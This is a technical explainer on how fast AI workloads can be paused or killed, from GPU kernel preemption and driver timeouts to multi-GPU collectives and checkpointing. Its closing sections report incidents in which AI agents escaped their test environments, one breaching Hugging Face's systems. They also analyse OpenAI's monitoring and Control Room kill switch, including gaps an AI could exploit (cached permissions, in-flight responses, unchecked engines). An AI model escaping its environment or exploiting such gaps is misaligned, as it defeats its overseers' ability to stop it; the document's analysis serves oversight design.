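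A missing interrupt can have a much larger effect when the scheduler handles whole jobs. On a laptop with an NPU3720, Shen and colleagues ran a program that blurs a video call's background at 25 frames per second alongside one that transcribes speech. Each transcription took about 0.8 seconds, and the 99th-percentile gap between frames was 880 ms. Giving the video strict priority restored the frame rate, but the transcription fell behind and lost text. A policy based on how much time each job had to spare reduced the 99th-percentile gap to 95 ms without losing any text.

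Suspending background work on one accelerator may not be enough to protect an urgent job if other accelerators share the chip. On a Jetson Orin and an Intel laptop chip, background work on the GPU competed with urgent work on the NPU for memory bandwidth and power. When XSched controlled only the NPU, the urgent job's 99th-percentile latency was 1.67 times its undisturbed value on the Jetson and 1.55 times on the Intel chip. When XSched also suspended the GPU's background work, those ratios fell to 1.18 and 1.09.

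### How AMD saves a running kernel

AMD's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 or 64, which AMD calls waves. *drm/amdkfd* (Kuehling, 2017), a proposed change to AMD's Linux driver for compute work, describes a feature called compute wave save and restore, which stops waves partway, saves their state and resumes them later. The trap handler, a routine that runs on the compute units, helps save the state. AMD's hardware team writes most of this routine, and AMD supplies it in compiled form with the source code for reference.

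Each queue has its own memory for saved state, which the program sets aside when it creates the queue. The size depends on how many waves the chip can run at once, so the driver doesn't have to find memory in the middle of a stop. On a large GPU, this is a lot of data. The MI300X, a data-centre GPU, has 304 compute units, each with 512 KB of vector registers and 64 KB of shared memory, and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 TB per second. That makes about 180 MB, so

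minimum saving time = 180 MB / 5.3 TB/s ≈ 34 µs,

compared with about 20 µs for an H100.

Firmware on the GPU normally decides which queues run, and rotates them when there are more queues than the GPU has slots for. The driver can also schedule queues itself. Joshi's *drm/amdkfd* extended save and restore to this second mode, so the driver can either reset a queue's waves, which kills the work, or save them, which pauses it. This choice is internal to the driver, which REEF had to modify.

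If a queue doesn't yield within a set time, 9 seconds by default, the driver treats the scheduler as hung and normally tries to recover with a reset. Engineers can instead configure the driver to halt so they can examine the fault.

Cornwall, in *drm/amdkfd*, fixed a fault on AMD's GFX11 GPUs that could cause a hang if the driver tried to save a thread block's state while some of its waves were waiting at a barrier. Barriers are common in matrix multiplication, so the fault could have affected ordinary AI kernels. The fix needed both a new trap handler and new firmware, so an operator who relies on saving state to pause kernels has to check the versions of both.

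Researchers can use AMD's open driver code to see which commands the driver sends, but not how long the GPU takes to carry them out. In *Developing Real-Time GPU-Sharing Platforms for Artificial-Intelligence Applications*, Otterness (2022) complains that GPU makers publish enough for programmers to write correct software but not enough to predict its timing. He had to run experiments to learn how AMD's and NVIDIA's GPUs handle queues from competing processes.

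### How Intel's driver escalates

Intel's GPUs have several engines, which handle graphics and computing, copying, and video. When two jobs of equal priority need the same engine, Intel's i915 driver for Linux switches between them every millisecond by default. When a more important job arrives, the running one has to yield at its next arbitration point, a place where the hardware can switch. If it doesn't, the driver escalates:

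1. *Heartbeat.* Every 2.5 seconds, the driver sends a small request to each active engine. If the request doesn't finish, the driver raises its priority until it outranks the running job. This detects a stuck job even when nobody else needs the engine.
2. *Preemption request.* The heartbeat, or any more important job, requires the running job to yield.
3. *Timeout.* The driver allows 640 ms for this on most engines and 7.5 seconds on engines that can run compute work. The longer limit gives long kernels more time to reach an arbitration point.
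4. *Reset.* The driver stops sending work, waits up to 100 ms for the engine to settle and then resets it.

If a compute job never yields, a more important job therefore waits up to

7.5 + 0.1 = 7.6 seconds

plus the time for the reset. On an engine with the 640 ms limit, it waits 0.74 seconds plus the reset.

As on Windows, these steps don't stop an endless loop that yields on request, so i915 has a separate limit that ends any single submission after 20 seconds. A persistent kernel that is working properly would also exceed this limit.

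An administrator can change all of these values, and can disable the heartbeat interval, the preemption timeout or the 20-second limit by setting it to zero. Without heartbeats, the driver no longer detects hangs automatically. The driver may also set different defaults for certain GPUs when it starts. Two servers with the same GPU could therefore have very different stopping times, so an operator has to check the settings on each.

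Intel's newer driver, xe, is stricter. It allows 640 ms for preemption by default, and administrators can set this anywhere from 1 µs to 10 seconds, but even they must rebuild the Linux kernel to go higher. Jobs have a default limit of 5 seconds and the same 10-second ceiling, but programs can request a long-running mode that exempts them from the job limit. The preemption timeout is therefore the more useful limit for AI work.

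### Why a checkpoint is cheap on a systolic array

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flows in step. *PREMA* simulates a similar chip with a 128 by 128 grid. The chip loads a 128 by 128 tile of the model's weights into the grid, then streams the inputs through and collects the results in a buffer at the other end.

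One instruction processes one tile. If H and W are the height and width of the weight tile and A is the number of input columns, it takes

A + H + 2W

clock cycles, provided that memory can deliver the next tile in time. With 1,024 input columns, this comes to

1,024 + 128 + 2 × 128 = 1,408 cycles,

or 2 µs at the chip's 700 MHz. The simulated chip can switch tasks after each of these instructions. A GPU can stop at almost any instruction, but then has to save the registers of thousands of threads.

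The systolic array has much less to save. Weights don't change during inference and the chip's main memory already holds a copy, so only intermediate results need saving. These take up at most 8 MB. *PREMA* compares three ways to make room for an urgent task:

| Option | Average delay | What the interrupted task loses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 12 µs | The time to save and reload its results |
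| Kill | None in the simulation | All its work so far |
| Drain | 5.3 ms | Nothing |

Unlike on GPUs, "drain" here means that the chip finishes the entire inference. This took between 0.5 and 45 ms for the eight models in the study.

The longest checkpoint, which saved all 8 MB, took 59 µs. At the chip's rated 358 GB per second, copying that much should take about 23 µs, so either the copy ran at less than half that speed or the routine spent time on something else.

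Killing the running task helped the urgent task barely more than checkpointing it. Compared with first come, first served, the urgent task's slowdown from sharing fell by a factor of 3.08 with kills and 3.06 with checkpoints. Discarding several milliseconds of work to save 12 µs makes little sense. A paused task keeps its earlier results in the chip's main memory, where they can take up hundreds of megabytes.

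### How PREMA decides whether to interrupt

*PREMA*'s scheduler gives each task 1, 3 or 9 tokens for low, medium or high priority. Every 0.25 ms, and whenever a task arrives or finishes, it

1. gives each waiting task more tokens, depending on its priority and how long it has waited relative to its normal running time;
2. rounds the highest token count down to 1, 3 or 9 and passes over tasks with fewer tokens than that;
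3. picks the remaining task with the shortest predicted running time;
4. decides whether to checkpoint the running task or let it finish.

For the last step, let P be the predicted total time of the running task and R the time it still needs, and let P′ and R′ be the same for the new task. The running task may finish if

R′ / P > R / P′.

The left side is how much an interruption would delay the running task relative to its length, and the right side is how much waiting would delay the new task.

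Suppose the running task takes 10 ms in total and has 1 ms left, while the new task needs 5 ms. Then 5/10 is greater than 1/5, so the scheduler lets the running task finish. If the running task had 8 ms left, 5/10 would be less than 8/5, and the scheduler would interrupt it.

This comparison ignores priority. If an urgent task needs 40 ms and the running task has just begun its 10 ms, then 40/10 is greater than 10/40 and the urgent task has to wait the full 10 ms. But an order to stop needs almost no time on the chip, so R′ is close to zero, R / P′ is very large, and the scheduler checkpoints the running task immediately.

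In the simulations, the average slowdown from sharing was 7.8 times lower than with first-come, first-served scheduling, and throughput was 1.4 times higher. The 95th-percentile latency of high-priority tasks fell from an average of 21 times its undisturbed value to 1.4 times.

These results depend on good predictions, which were off by only 1.6%. Most of the models do a fixed amount of work for a given input. For translation and speech recognition, *PREMA* estimates the length of the output from the length of the input. This would work poorly for a chatbot, where a short question can have a long answer, but a scheduler could predict each decode step separately.

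### Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium

*PREMA* checked its simulated running times against a real TPU, but the ability to interrupt a task was the paper's own addition. Shen and colleagues list TPUs among the accelerators that run work in order of arrival without preemption. They didn't test XSched on a TPU or on Trainium, Amazon Web Services' chip for AI models, so their measured delays don't cover either.

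A launch gate should still be able to stop these chips between programs, since Level 1 requires little of the hardware. The delay depends on how much work the compiler puts into one program, and compilers for both chips can turn an entire training step into a single program. If a step takes 2 seconds and another is already waiting on the chip, a stop could take 4 seconds. During text generation, a program that covers one decode step would usually end within tens of milliseconds.

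Cloud providers also use "preemption" and "interruption" to mean taking back a virtual machine rented at a discount, which ends everything running on it. The provider chooses any notice period, so that period doesn't measure how quickly the chip can stop a program.

### Design choices that make a stop bounded

For a chip that can interrupt its work, let p be the longest time between safe points (places where it can stop), S the most state it may have to save and B the bandwidth available for saving it. Then

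D ≤ p + S / B.

In *PREMA*'s simulation, this would be about 2 + 59 = 61 µs. The limit is convincing because both terms depend mainly on the chip's design. A programmer can't make one matrix instruction run for a second or exceed the buffer's 8 MB capacity. On a device that stops only between commands, p is the duration of the longest command, which depends on the programmer and the compiler.

If the work never reaches a safe point, the delay depends on the timeout T, any wait w before the reset, and the time r for the reset itself:

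D ≤ T + w + r.

The timeout T has to be longer than any healthy job takes to yield, or the driver will reset healthy jobs. Frequent safe points and a small state let jobs yield sooner, so they also allow a shorter timeout. With a normal delay of at most 61 µs, a timeout of 1 ms would leave a 16-fold margin. Intel allows 7.5 seconds for compute work because some kernels take a long time to yield.

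The timeout must work without the program's cooperation, and it should start when the operator orders the program to stop. Intel's preemption timer starts only when higher-priority work arrives, so an operator would have to submit such work or wait for a heartbeat.

A device that can't interrupt a command could still stop within a bounded time, as long as it has a working reset. The host would block new launches, wait for the commands already on the device, and reset the device if they took too long. On the DLA, eight ResNet-152 commands should finish within 5.3 ms, so a 50 ms timeout would be more than long enough. An endless loop would then occupy the device for 50 ms plus the reset time.

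The shortest timeout an operator can reasonably choose also depends on which jobs the reset ends. A false alarm loses some of one tenant's work if the reset ends only the job that failed to yield, but if it clears a GPU that ten tenants share, nine other jobs end too. That is a strong reason to choose a longer timeout. Intel's driver can reset one engine while the others keep working, and its 100 ms wait gives other jobs a chance to leave that engine first. REEF's kill ends every running kernel, so it doesn't protect other jobs in this way.

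## What does it take to pause or kill a model that spans many GPUs?

Many AI models run on several GPUs because one would be too small or too slow. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every layer and computes part of that layer's result, and the GPUs must combine these partial results before continuing. In data-parallel training, each GPU runs its own copy of the model on different examples, and the GPUs average their updates after every step.

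GPUs that run a model together exchange data through collectives, operations in which every GPU in a group takes part. The most common is all-reduce, which adds up one array from each GPU and gives all of them the total. On NVIDIA GPUs, the kernels for these operations usually come from the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library (NCCL). Each GPU runs its own collective kernel, which sends data to the others and keeps reading a memory location until their data arrives.

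If an operator stops one GPU out of eight, the other seven continue to the next collective and wait there. With tensor parallelism, they reach it within about one layer, so the model stops producing tokens almost immediately. But this doesn't free the seven GPUs for other work, because the waiting kernels stay on the SMs, where they use power and show up as busy in monitoring tools.

### Why the whole group has to stop together

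Draining one GPU at a time can fail. Suppose GPU 1 stops just before an all-reduce that GPU 2 has already started. The blocks on GPU 2 can't finish without data from GPU 1, so GPU 2 can't finish draining until GPU 1 resumes. To drain the group, the host has to choose a point that every GPU can reach, such as the end of a decode step, and let them all run to it.

Two jobs that share GPUs can also deadlock. If job A's all-reduce fills GPU 1 while job B's fills GPU 2, each waits for a counterpart that has no room to start on the other GPU. Time-slicing breaks the deadlock, but progress can be slow. A ring all-reduce across eight GPUs takes 2 × (8 − 1) = 14 steps, so if every step has to wait for the other job's 2 ms slice to end, the operation takes 28 ms longer.

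Killing a collective and running it again doesn't work. *Valve* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) points out that all-reduce isn't idempotent, which rules out REEF's method and the kill that XSched uses. If two GPUs hold 3 and 5, an all-reduce that sums them and overwrites its input leaves 8 on both, and a second run would leave 16. Full preemption is safer because an interrupted collective can resume where it stopped while the other GPUs wait.

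Even if the operator stops all N GPUs at the same moment, the job occupies some of them until the slowest one has stopped:

D = max(D₁, D₂, …, D_N).

If each GPU independently has a 1% chance of exceeding a certain delay, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^N. That is 8% for 8 GPUs and more than 99.99% for 1,000. A very large job should therefore expect a delay of at least about the 99th percentile for a single GPU.

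### How NCCL aborts a collective

NCCL doesn't limit how long a collective kernel waits for a slow peer. A program can end the wait by calling `ncclCommAbort`, which sets a flag that NCCL's kernels check while they wait, and the kernels then exit. The call affects only the process that makes it, so every process in the group must call it.

An NCCL abort kills the operation rather than pausing it. The arrays may contain partial sums, and the group can't reuse its communicator (NCCL's record of the group and its connections). To continue, the processes have to create a new communicator and go back to a consistent state, usually a checkpoint. The abort also doesn't end kernels outside NCCL, such as the custom all-reduce kernels that some inference engines use for small amounts of data.

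PyTorch adds a time limit to each collective, which a background thread on the host monitors. If a collective exceeds the limit, PyTorch aborts it and ends the process, because later kernels might otherwise use corrupted data. The default limit is 10 minutes for NCCL and 30 minutes for other communication libraries. With NCCL, if one process stalls without exiting, the others may hold their GPUs for 10 minutes. If a process dies, the program that launched the job often detects this sooner and ends the rest.

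PyTorch's time limit on collectives can also turn a pause into a kill. If an operator suspends all the GPUs of a training job in the middle of an all-reduce but leaves the host processes running, PyTorch treats the collective as stuck after 10 minutes and ends the job. An operator who plans a longer pause has to raise the limit beforehand or pause the job between collectives.

### Pausing a whole server with Valve

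The fastest pause leaves the model in GPU memory. Tencent runs Valve on servers where language models answer users' requests ("online" work) and process batches in the background ("offline" work):

1. A library in the online process watches its kernel launches. When the process goes from idle to busy, Valve disables the channels of all offline work on the server.
2. Each GPU interrupts the running offline kernel and saves its registers and other on-chip state.
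3. Once the online process has been idle for long enough, Valve enables the channels again and the kernels continue.

CUDA doesn't expose a program's channels to it, so Valve reads the channel identifiers from the driver calls a process makes at startup.

On a server with eight GPUs, disabling the channels initially took more than 5 ms. The driver held a lock shared by all the GPUs while it handled each command, so the delay grew with the number of GPUs. Liu and colleagues found that inference doesn't need this lock, and they changed one line of the driver to send each command straight to its GPU without it. This reduced the delay to less than 1 ms.

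Valve claims to bound preemption latency and preemption rate jointly. The rate matters because short interruptions add up. A language model leaves a short gap between decode steps. GPreempt, which relies on time slices, runs background work in these gaps and has to preempt it each time. At 0.2 ms per switch, that could add 100 ms to a 500-token answer. Valve runs background work only after the online process has been idle for twice the longest gap measured between decode steps. Each request should then cause at most one interruption, so the extra delay should stay below 1 ms.

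Both limits are based on measurements. If the longest measured gap is 10 ms, Valve waits 20 ms before letting offline work resume, so a 25 ms gap in the middle of a request would cause a second interruption. Liu and colleagues neither prove the 1 ms limit nor report the distribution of the delays, so this limit is a weaker kind of bound than the one in *GCAPS*.

Online requests may also need memory that offline work is using for its key-value (KV) cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far. In that case, Valve first pauses the offline work and then takes part of its cache. It points the offline model's addresses for that memory to a spare "quarantine" page, so that resumed kernels read meaningless values instead of crashing. The inference engine then discards the affected results and recomputes them, which requires patching fewer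 than 20 lines of the engine's code.

Valve keeps some memory in reserve to make this less frequent. It multiplies the reserve when online work has used 90% of it and shrinks it slowly when demand is low. The operator sets a target rate that determines how fast the reserve shrinks, but a sudden burst can still push the actual rate above the target.

Liu and colleagues report more than three months of production use on 8,054 GPUs (8,045 in their evaluation section). Over one week, offline work ran 34.6% of the time on average, equivalent to about 2,790 GPUs running continuously. It completed as much work as 2,170 dedicated GPUs would have, about 78% of what was ideally possible in that running time.

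Liu and colleagues measured online delay in a smaller test, replaying ten pairs of production workloads on a test cluster. The time to the first token increased by less than 5%, and the time per later token by less than 2%. Scheduling at kernel boundaries did worse because CUDA graphs turned each decode step into one unit, and GPreempt did worse because it interrupted so often.

An offline model that spans several GPUs runs at the pace of the GPU with the least free time. Valve therefore places such a model only on GPUs that are busy with online work at nearly the same times. For every pair of GPUs, the time when both are busy must be at least 95% of the time when either is. If one is busy from second 0 to 10 and the other from second 5 to 15, the ratio is 5/15, or 33%, and Valve rejects the pair.

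An operator could use the same mechanism to pause a model indefinitely, if the host software tolerates the wait. But Valve controls each server separately. For a job that spans a hundred servers, the operator would have to disable the channels on all hundred, and the job's GPUs would spin in collectives until the last command arrived.

### The cost of freeing the memory

Valve's pause takes less than a millisecond because the weights stay where they are. If another large model needs the space, someone has to move them. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and a link to the host that carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so copying everything out takes at least

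80 / 64 = 1.25 s.

Copying one GPU's 80 GB of memory to the host at 64 GB per second takes 1.25 s. Saving only the chip's registers and shared memory takes at least 20 µs, about 60,000 times less. Eight GPUs with separate links could all copy their memory in the same 1.25 s, but the host would need 640 GB of free memory that can accept 512 GB per second.

A scheduler can avoid much of this copying during inference because the weights don't change and the host may already have a copy. Each training step changes the weights and other data of similar or greater size, so a pause has to save both to avoid losing work.

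### Checkpointing a GPU process

NVIDIA offers a way to take a running process off the GPU without changing its program. NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* describes four operations, which are available only on Linux:

1. *Lock* blocks the process's further CUDA calls.
2. *Checkpoint* copies its GPU memory to the host and releases the GPU.
3. *Restore* copies the memory back, onto the same GPU or another of the same type.
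4. *Unlock* lets the process make CUDA calls again.

In its introduction to cuda-checkpoint, the command-line tool for locking and copying, NVIDIA explains that work already submitted has to finish between those two steps. A checkpoint therefore starts by letting kernels run to completion, even though the hardware could interrupt them. If a kernel never ends, the lock never succeeds. A caller can set a time limit, but when it expires, the process keeps running.

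The tool handles only the GPU side. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combines it with CRIU, an open-source program that saves Linux processes. If an operator pauses only the GPU task, a new one could soon be running. The paper gives the example of Ollama, a program for running language models, which restarts a GPU task when it detects that the task is unresponsive. To prevent this, CRIUgpu also suspends the host threads. It has to lock the GPU side first, because locking a process that is already frozen blocks until the process resumes. If the lock takes longer than 10 seconds, CRIUgpu by default cancels the attempt and tries to put everything back as it was.

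AMD's driver instead pauses the process and preempts its queues, saving the state of running kernels along with the memory, so a checkpoint doesn't have to wait for a long kernel to finish.

Stoyanov and colleagues measured these average times while training two models on an H100, with the GPU's data kept in host memory:

| Operation | GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) |
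|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.24 s | 0.5 s |
| Copy to host and release | 4.9 s | 28 s |
| Restore | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| Unlock | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |

The larger job had 58 GB in GPU memory, so the copy ran at about 2 GB per second, or 3% of the link's capacity, and took far longer than the 1.25 s minimum. However, the model stops computing much sooner than its memory becomes free, because the GPU has finished its work by the end of the lock.

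Saving the whole process to disk took longer still. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a checkpoint took 77 s on the H100 and 146 s on an A100, and restoring took 39 s and 99 s. Checkpointing GPT-2 Small took 13 s on one A100, 26 s on two and 55 s on four. The time grew in proportion to the data, so more GPUs and links didn't shorten it.

Doubleword's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* demonstrates the tool on a program that keeps a counter in GPU memory. After a checkpoint, the program no longer appears in nvidia-smi, but when it is restored, the counter continues from 101 to 102. So an operator who relies on nvidia-smi could mistake a paused model for one that has ended.

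### What checkpointing doesn't support

The main gap in checkpointing is support for jobs that span many GPUs. Stoyanov and colleagues checkpointed several GPUs in one server, but in early 2025 NVIDIA's checkpoint tool didn't support programs that use NCCL. One likely difficulty is the order in which the tool locks processes. If it locks one process and a peer then starts an all-reduce, the peer's kernel waits for a matching kernel that the locked process can't launch. The tool can't lock the peer until the peer's kernel ends.

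Support for checkpointing models is still limited. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* describes a preview feature that starts copies of a model from a checkpoint in about 10 seconds instead of a minute. It works with the inference engines vLLM and SGLang on a single GPU. Support for several GPUs in one server is "highly experimental" with vLLM and unfinished with SGLang, and the feature does not yet work across servers with either engine. It also does not support image-and-text models, embedding models or diffusion models.

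Another obstacle is that CRIU can't capture a live network connection to another machine. In NVIDIA's solution, the program brings itself to a quiet state before the checkpoint and rebuilds its connections afterwards. This makes sense for starting models faster, but it means a pause depends on the program's cooperation.

Checkpointing also fails under Confidential Computing, which protects a customer's data on the GPU from the server's owner. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing* confirms that the combination isn't supported and notes that a malicious owner could move the customer's data to another machine. The owner can still kill the job, but can't checkpoint it first.

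*PhoenixOS* (2024) copies GPU memory while the application keeps running. If a kernel changed data during the copy, the result would mix old and new values. PhoenixOS therefore works out which buffers each kernel uses (a matrix multiplication usually uses only three) and tracks how data passes from one kernel to the next.

Copying in the background shortens the interruption for a job that will carry on. It could also speed up a pause if most of the data hasn't changed since the copy, as with weights during inference. It would help less in training, where each step makes much of the copy out of date. It doesn't help an operator who wants the GPU to stop computing immediately, because the job benefits only if it keeps running.

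### Pausing GLM-5.2 in seconds

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds pausing into the inference engine instead. The system, developed at Ant Group, lends the GPUs of idle online models to background models. The largest one tested, GLM-5.2, takes up 373 GB across eight H20 GPUs.

ModelLess keeps a copy of the weights in host memory, so it can free the GPUs without copying the weights out. When the model was idle, releasing the memory took about 1 s, and bringing the model back took 2.9 to 4.4 s, compared with more than four minutes to start from scratch. But the first release after a start took 80 to 108 s, because the engine had to make the host copy. An operator who needed the memory soon after starting the model would have had to wait that long or kill the model.

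If requests are in progress, ModelLess

1. stops accepting new ones;
2. lets each running request finish its current step;
3. copies the requests' KV caches to host memory;
4. releases the GPU memory.

Pausing and resuming together took about 5 s for one request with 4,000 tokens of text, 7.3 s for eight requests with 32,000 tokens each, and 6 s for one request with 128,000 tokens. Reading those 128,000 tokens in again would have taken 62 s. Shi and colleagues also paused 99 answers to mathematics questions partway through and found no loss of accuracy.

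Shi and colleagues then ran GLM-5.2 in the background for four hours on a server that also hosted a small online model. Online requests interrupted it 41 times. The typical online request got its first token after 0.18 s, but the 99th percentile was 10.1 s because some requests had to wait for GLM-5.2 to leave the GPUs and the online model to return. Pausing produced at least 22% more background text per unit of GPU time than aborting requests and restarting them. They ran each method only once, on one server, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

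Operators can lend out much more GPU time if models return within a few seconds. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of requests to 1,100 GPUs and estimated that operators could lend out up to 38% of the GPU time if models returned in 5 s, but less than 8% if restarting took 240 s.

ModelLess depends on more software than Valve does to stop a model. The engine has to finish its current step before it can pause, so a stuck kernel or collective would block the pause. If any part of the procedure fails, the engine rejects new requests until ModelLess restores or rebuilds it, which is a sensible default. But a single program, the dispatcher, controls when models sleep and wake, and while it is down, ModelLess can't take GPUs back from a background model.

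### Eviction by the cluster manager

A cluster manager, the software that assigns jobs to servers, usually stops a job by asking its processes to exit and killing them if they don't. Kubernetes, a widely used one, sends SIGTERM, waits for a grace period of 30 seconds by default, and then sends SIGKILL. The same grace period applies when it removes a job to make room for a more important one. Whoever defines the job can choose a longer period, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to restrict that setting or override it when deleting the job.

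Slurm, which is common on research clusters, also waits 30 seconds by default between SIGTERM and SIGKILL. Administrators can give jobs extra notice before preempting them, but by default jobs get none. A process may still exist 60 seconds after SIGKILL, for instance because it is in an uninterruptible wait. Slurm then reports it as unkillable and normally stops sending new jobs to that server, which protects other jobs but doesn't end the process.

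Cluster managers can also lose contact with a server. By default, Kubernetes marks the server's jobs for deletion after five minutes and may start replacements elsewhere. The old processes may still be computing, and Kubernetes can't tell whether they are. Forcing the deletion removes the jobs from Kubernetes' records sooner but doesn't stop the processes.

Kubernetes normally evicts each pod (a group of containers on one server) separately. If it evicts one pod of a training job, the processes on other servers could wait in a collective operation for up to 10 minutes, PyTorch's default limit. The operator has to cancel the whole job to avoid this.

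If a training job on N GPUs saves a checkpoint at intervals of I and the kill comes at a random time, the average loss is

N × I / 2.

With 16,000 GPUs and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption loses an average of 15 minutes of work, or 4,000 GPU-hours. Stoyanov and colleagues cite a training run of this size, for the largest Llama 3.1 model, that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours each, these interruptions would have lost about 1.7 million GPU-hours of work.

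A job can use the grace period to save a final checkpoint if it can finish in time. CRIUgpu took 77 seconds to save an 8-billion-weight model, which is too long for a 30-second grace period. Training programs can be faster because they save only what they need to continue, and each GPU can write its own share. They should keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, since SIGKILL may arrive while they are still writing.

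## How much of the time needed to stop an AI system is spent on the GPU?

The blocking delay D begins when a stop request reaches the machine. In an emergency, a person or a monitoring system first has to notice the problem, decide to stop the model and send the order to the right place. The total time is

T = detection + decision + delivery + D.

An A100 can interrupt a kernel in about 0.2 ms, and killing a whole process took 3 seconds even on an old GPU. Detecting a problem and deciding to stop the system can take minutes or hours.

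### Noticing the problem and deciding to stop

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company now monitors its models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

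OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system detecting something concerning. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These targets allow an hour between the first sign of trouble and the order to pause, which is 18 million times as long as a 0.2 ms interruption. The hour doesn't include any time before monitoring detects the problem.

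Stopping an AI system within an hour may be soon enough. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the teams had taken their full 30 minutes to decide, they would have had more than 29 hours left. But OpenAI already knew about this incident when it ran the test, so the next one may be harder to detect.

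A second incident, in September 2026, shows how long the decision to stop a system can take. An agent in a training run escaped its permitted environment. The technology site Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether it should stop. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

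| Stage | OpenAI's stated times | September run |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes (target) | Within 15 minutes |
| Decision | 30 minutes (target) | About 2.5 hours, including delivery |
| Delivery | Up to 35 seconds with Control Room, introduced in November | Not reported separately |
| Blocking delay on the GPU | Not stated; about 0.2 ms to interrupt a kernel on an A100 | Not reported |

If the whole stop took 2 hours and 45 minutes and killing the processes took 3 seconds, the kill accounted for 0.03% of the total. At 50 tokens per second, a model can generate 450,000 tokens in two and a half hours, 1,750 in 35 seconds, and less than one in 0.2 ms.

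### When the GPU's share would matter

The GPU's share of the total would be much larger if a classifier could stop the model by itself. Suppose the model produces a token every 20 ms, the classifier raises an alarm after one token, and the order takes 1 ms to arrive. If the GPU then has to finish a decode step that has just begun, the stop takes

20 + 1 + 20 = 41 ms,

and the GPU accounts for about half of it.

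A classifier that runs at every token must have a very low false-alarm rate. If it raises a false alarm once in a million tokens, an agent writing 50 tokens per second would be stopped by mistake every 5.6 hours on average. Across 1,000 such agents, there would be a false stop every 20 seconds. This is a good reason to have slower investigators check each alarm before the agent is stopped, even though this adds to the delay.

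More checking also takes more computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

Waiting on the GPU may also take longer than all the other stages combined if a process is in an uninterruptible wait or the GPU no longer responds to the driver.

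### How Control Room stops a job

In early September, stopping a model at OpenAI still depended on people. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced a system that lets a monitor stop a job without waiting for a person. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks every research workload using model inference and can stop any of them.

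ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for an identifier. This links the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to carry out.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs.
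3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue, and generates a response only if the answer is yes.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the identifier as stopped. Control Room then refuses permission for the job's further requests.

The refusal applies to every engine and every model that the job uses.

Control Room works like a launch gate, but it holds back requests to a model instead of individual kernels. This suits inference better than killing a kernel because one engine can serve several jobs, and engines commonly process requests from different users in the same kernels. Killing such a kernel would interrupt all the requests in it, while Control Room can refuse one job and let the others continue.

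According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so a check there could easily break or go missing. The inference software has far fewer versions, and OpenAI manages them more centrally. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continually searches for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the check disabled. An engine that this search missed could keep serving a stopped job.

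### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says that a job becomes unable to make further progress within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an order. The delay comes from caching, because the system reuses a recent answer from Control Room instead of querying it for every request.

Suppose a job sends 100 requests per second to an engine. Checking every request with Control Room would take 3,000 queries over 30 seconds, while reusing each answer for 30 seconds would reduce that to one. But if someone stops the job one second after an approval, the engine will keep accepting the job's requests for another 29 seconds.

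In this example, if the stop order comes at a random moment, the average wait for one engine is 15 seconds. A job that uses many engines has to wait for the last permission to expire. If 100 engines renew their permissions at random times, the average wait is 29.7 seconds, close to the 30-second maximum.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. It could get close by having Control Room send each stop order directly to the engines. The expiry of cached permissions would then serve as a backup if an order got lost.

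### What may continue after the order

It is unclear whether Control Room cuts off a response that a model is already generating. Raj and ETV Bharat describe a check before each new request, but neither mentions one during a response. If the engine checked only at the start, a 32,000-token response that began just before the permission expired would run for nearly 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, continuing long after the 35 seconds were over.

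OpenAI's claim that no further progress is possible after 35 seconds can therefore be true only if every response is short or the engine also cuts off responses in progress. Cutting them off shouldn't be difficult, because an engine generates text in decode steps and can remove one request after the current step while continuing with the rest. This would usually take tens of milliseconds.

Cutting off a job's access to a model doesn't stop the job's own code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job may continue but can't get more output from a model through the controlled engines. An agent then can't plan its next action, but if it has already started a program that copies files, that program can finish without more tokens. Someone has to kill the program or cut its network connection separately.

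A training job might also keep using GPUs for a while to learn from responses it has already collected, so some of its kernels may still be running after Control Room's 35-second limit on obtaining new model output.

The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own claim. CIOL points out that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

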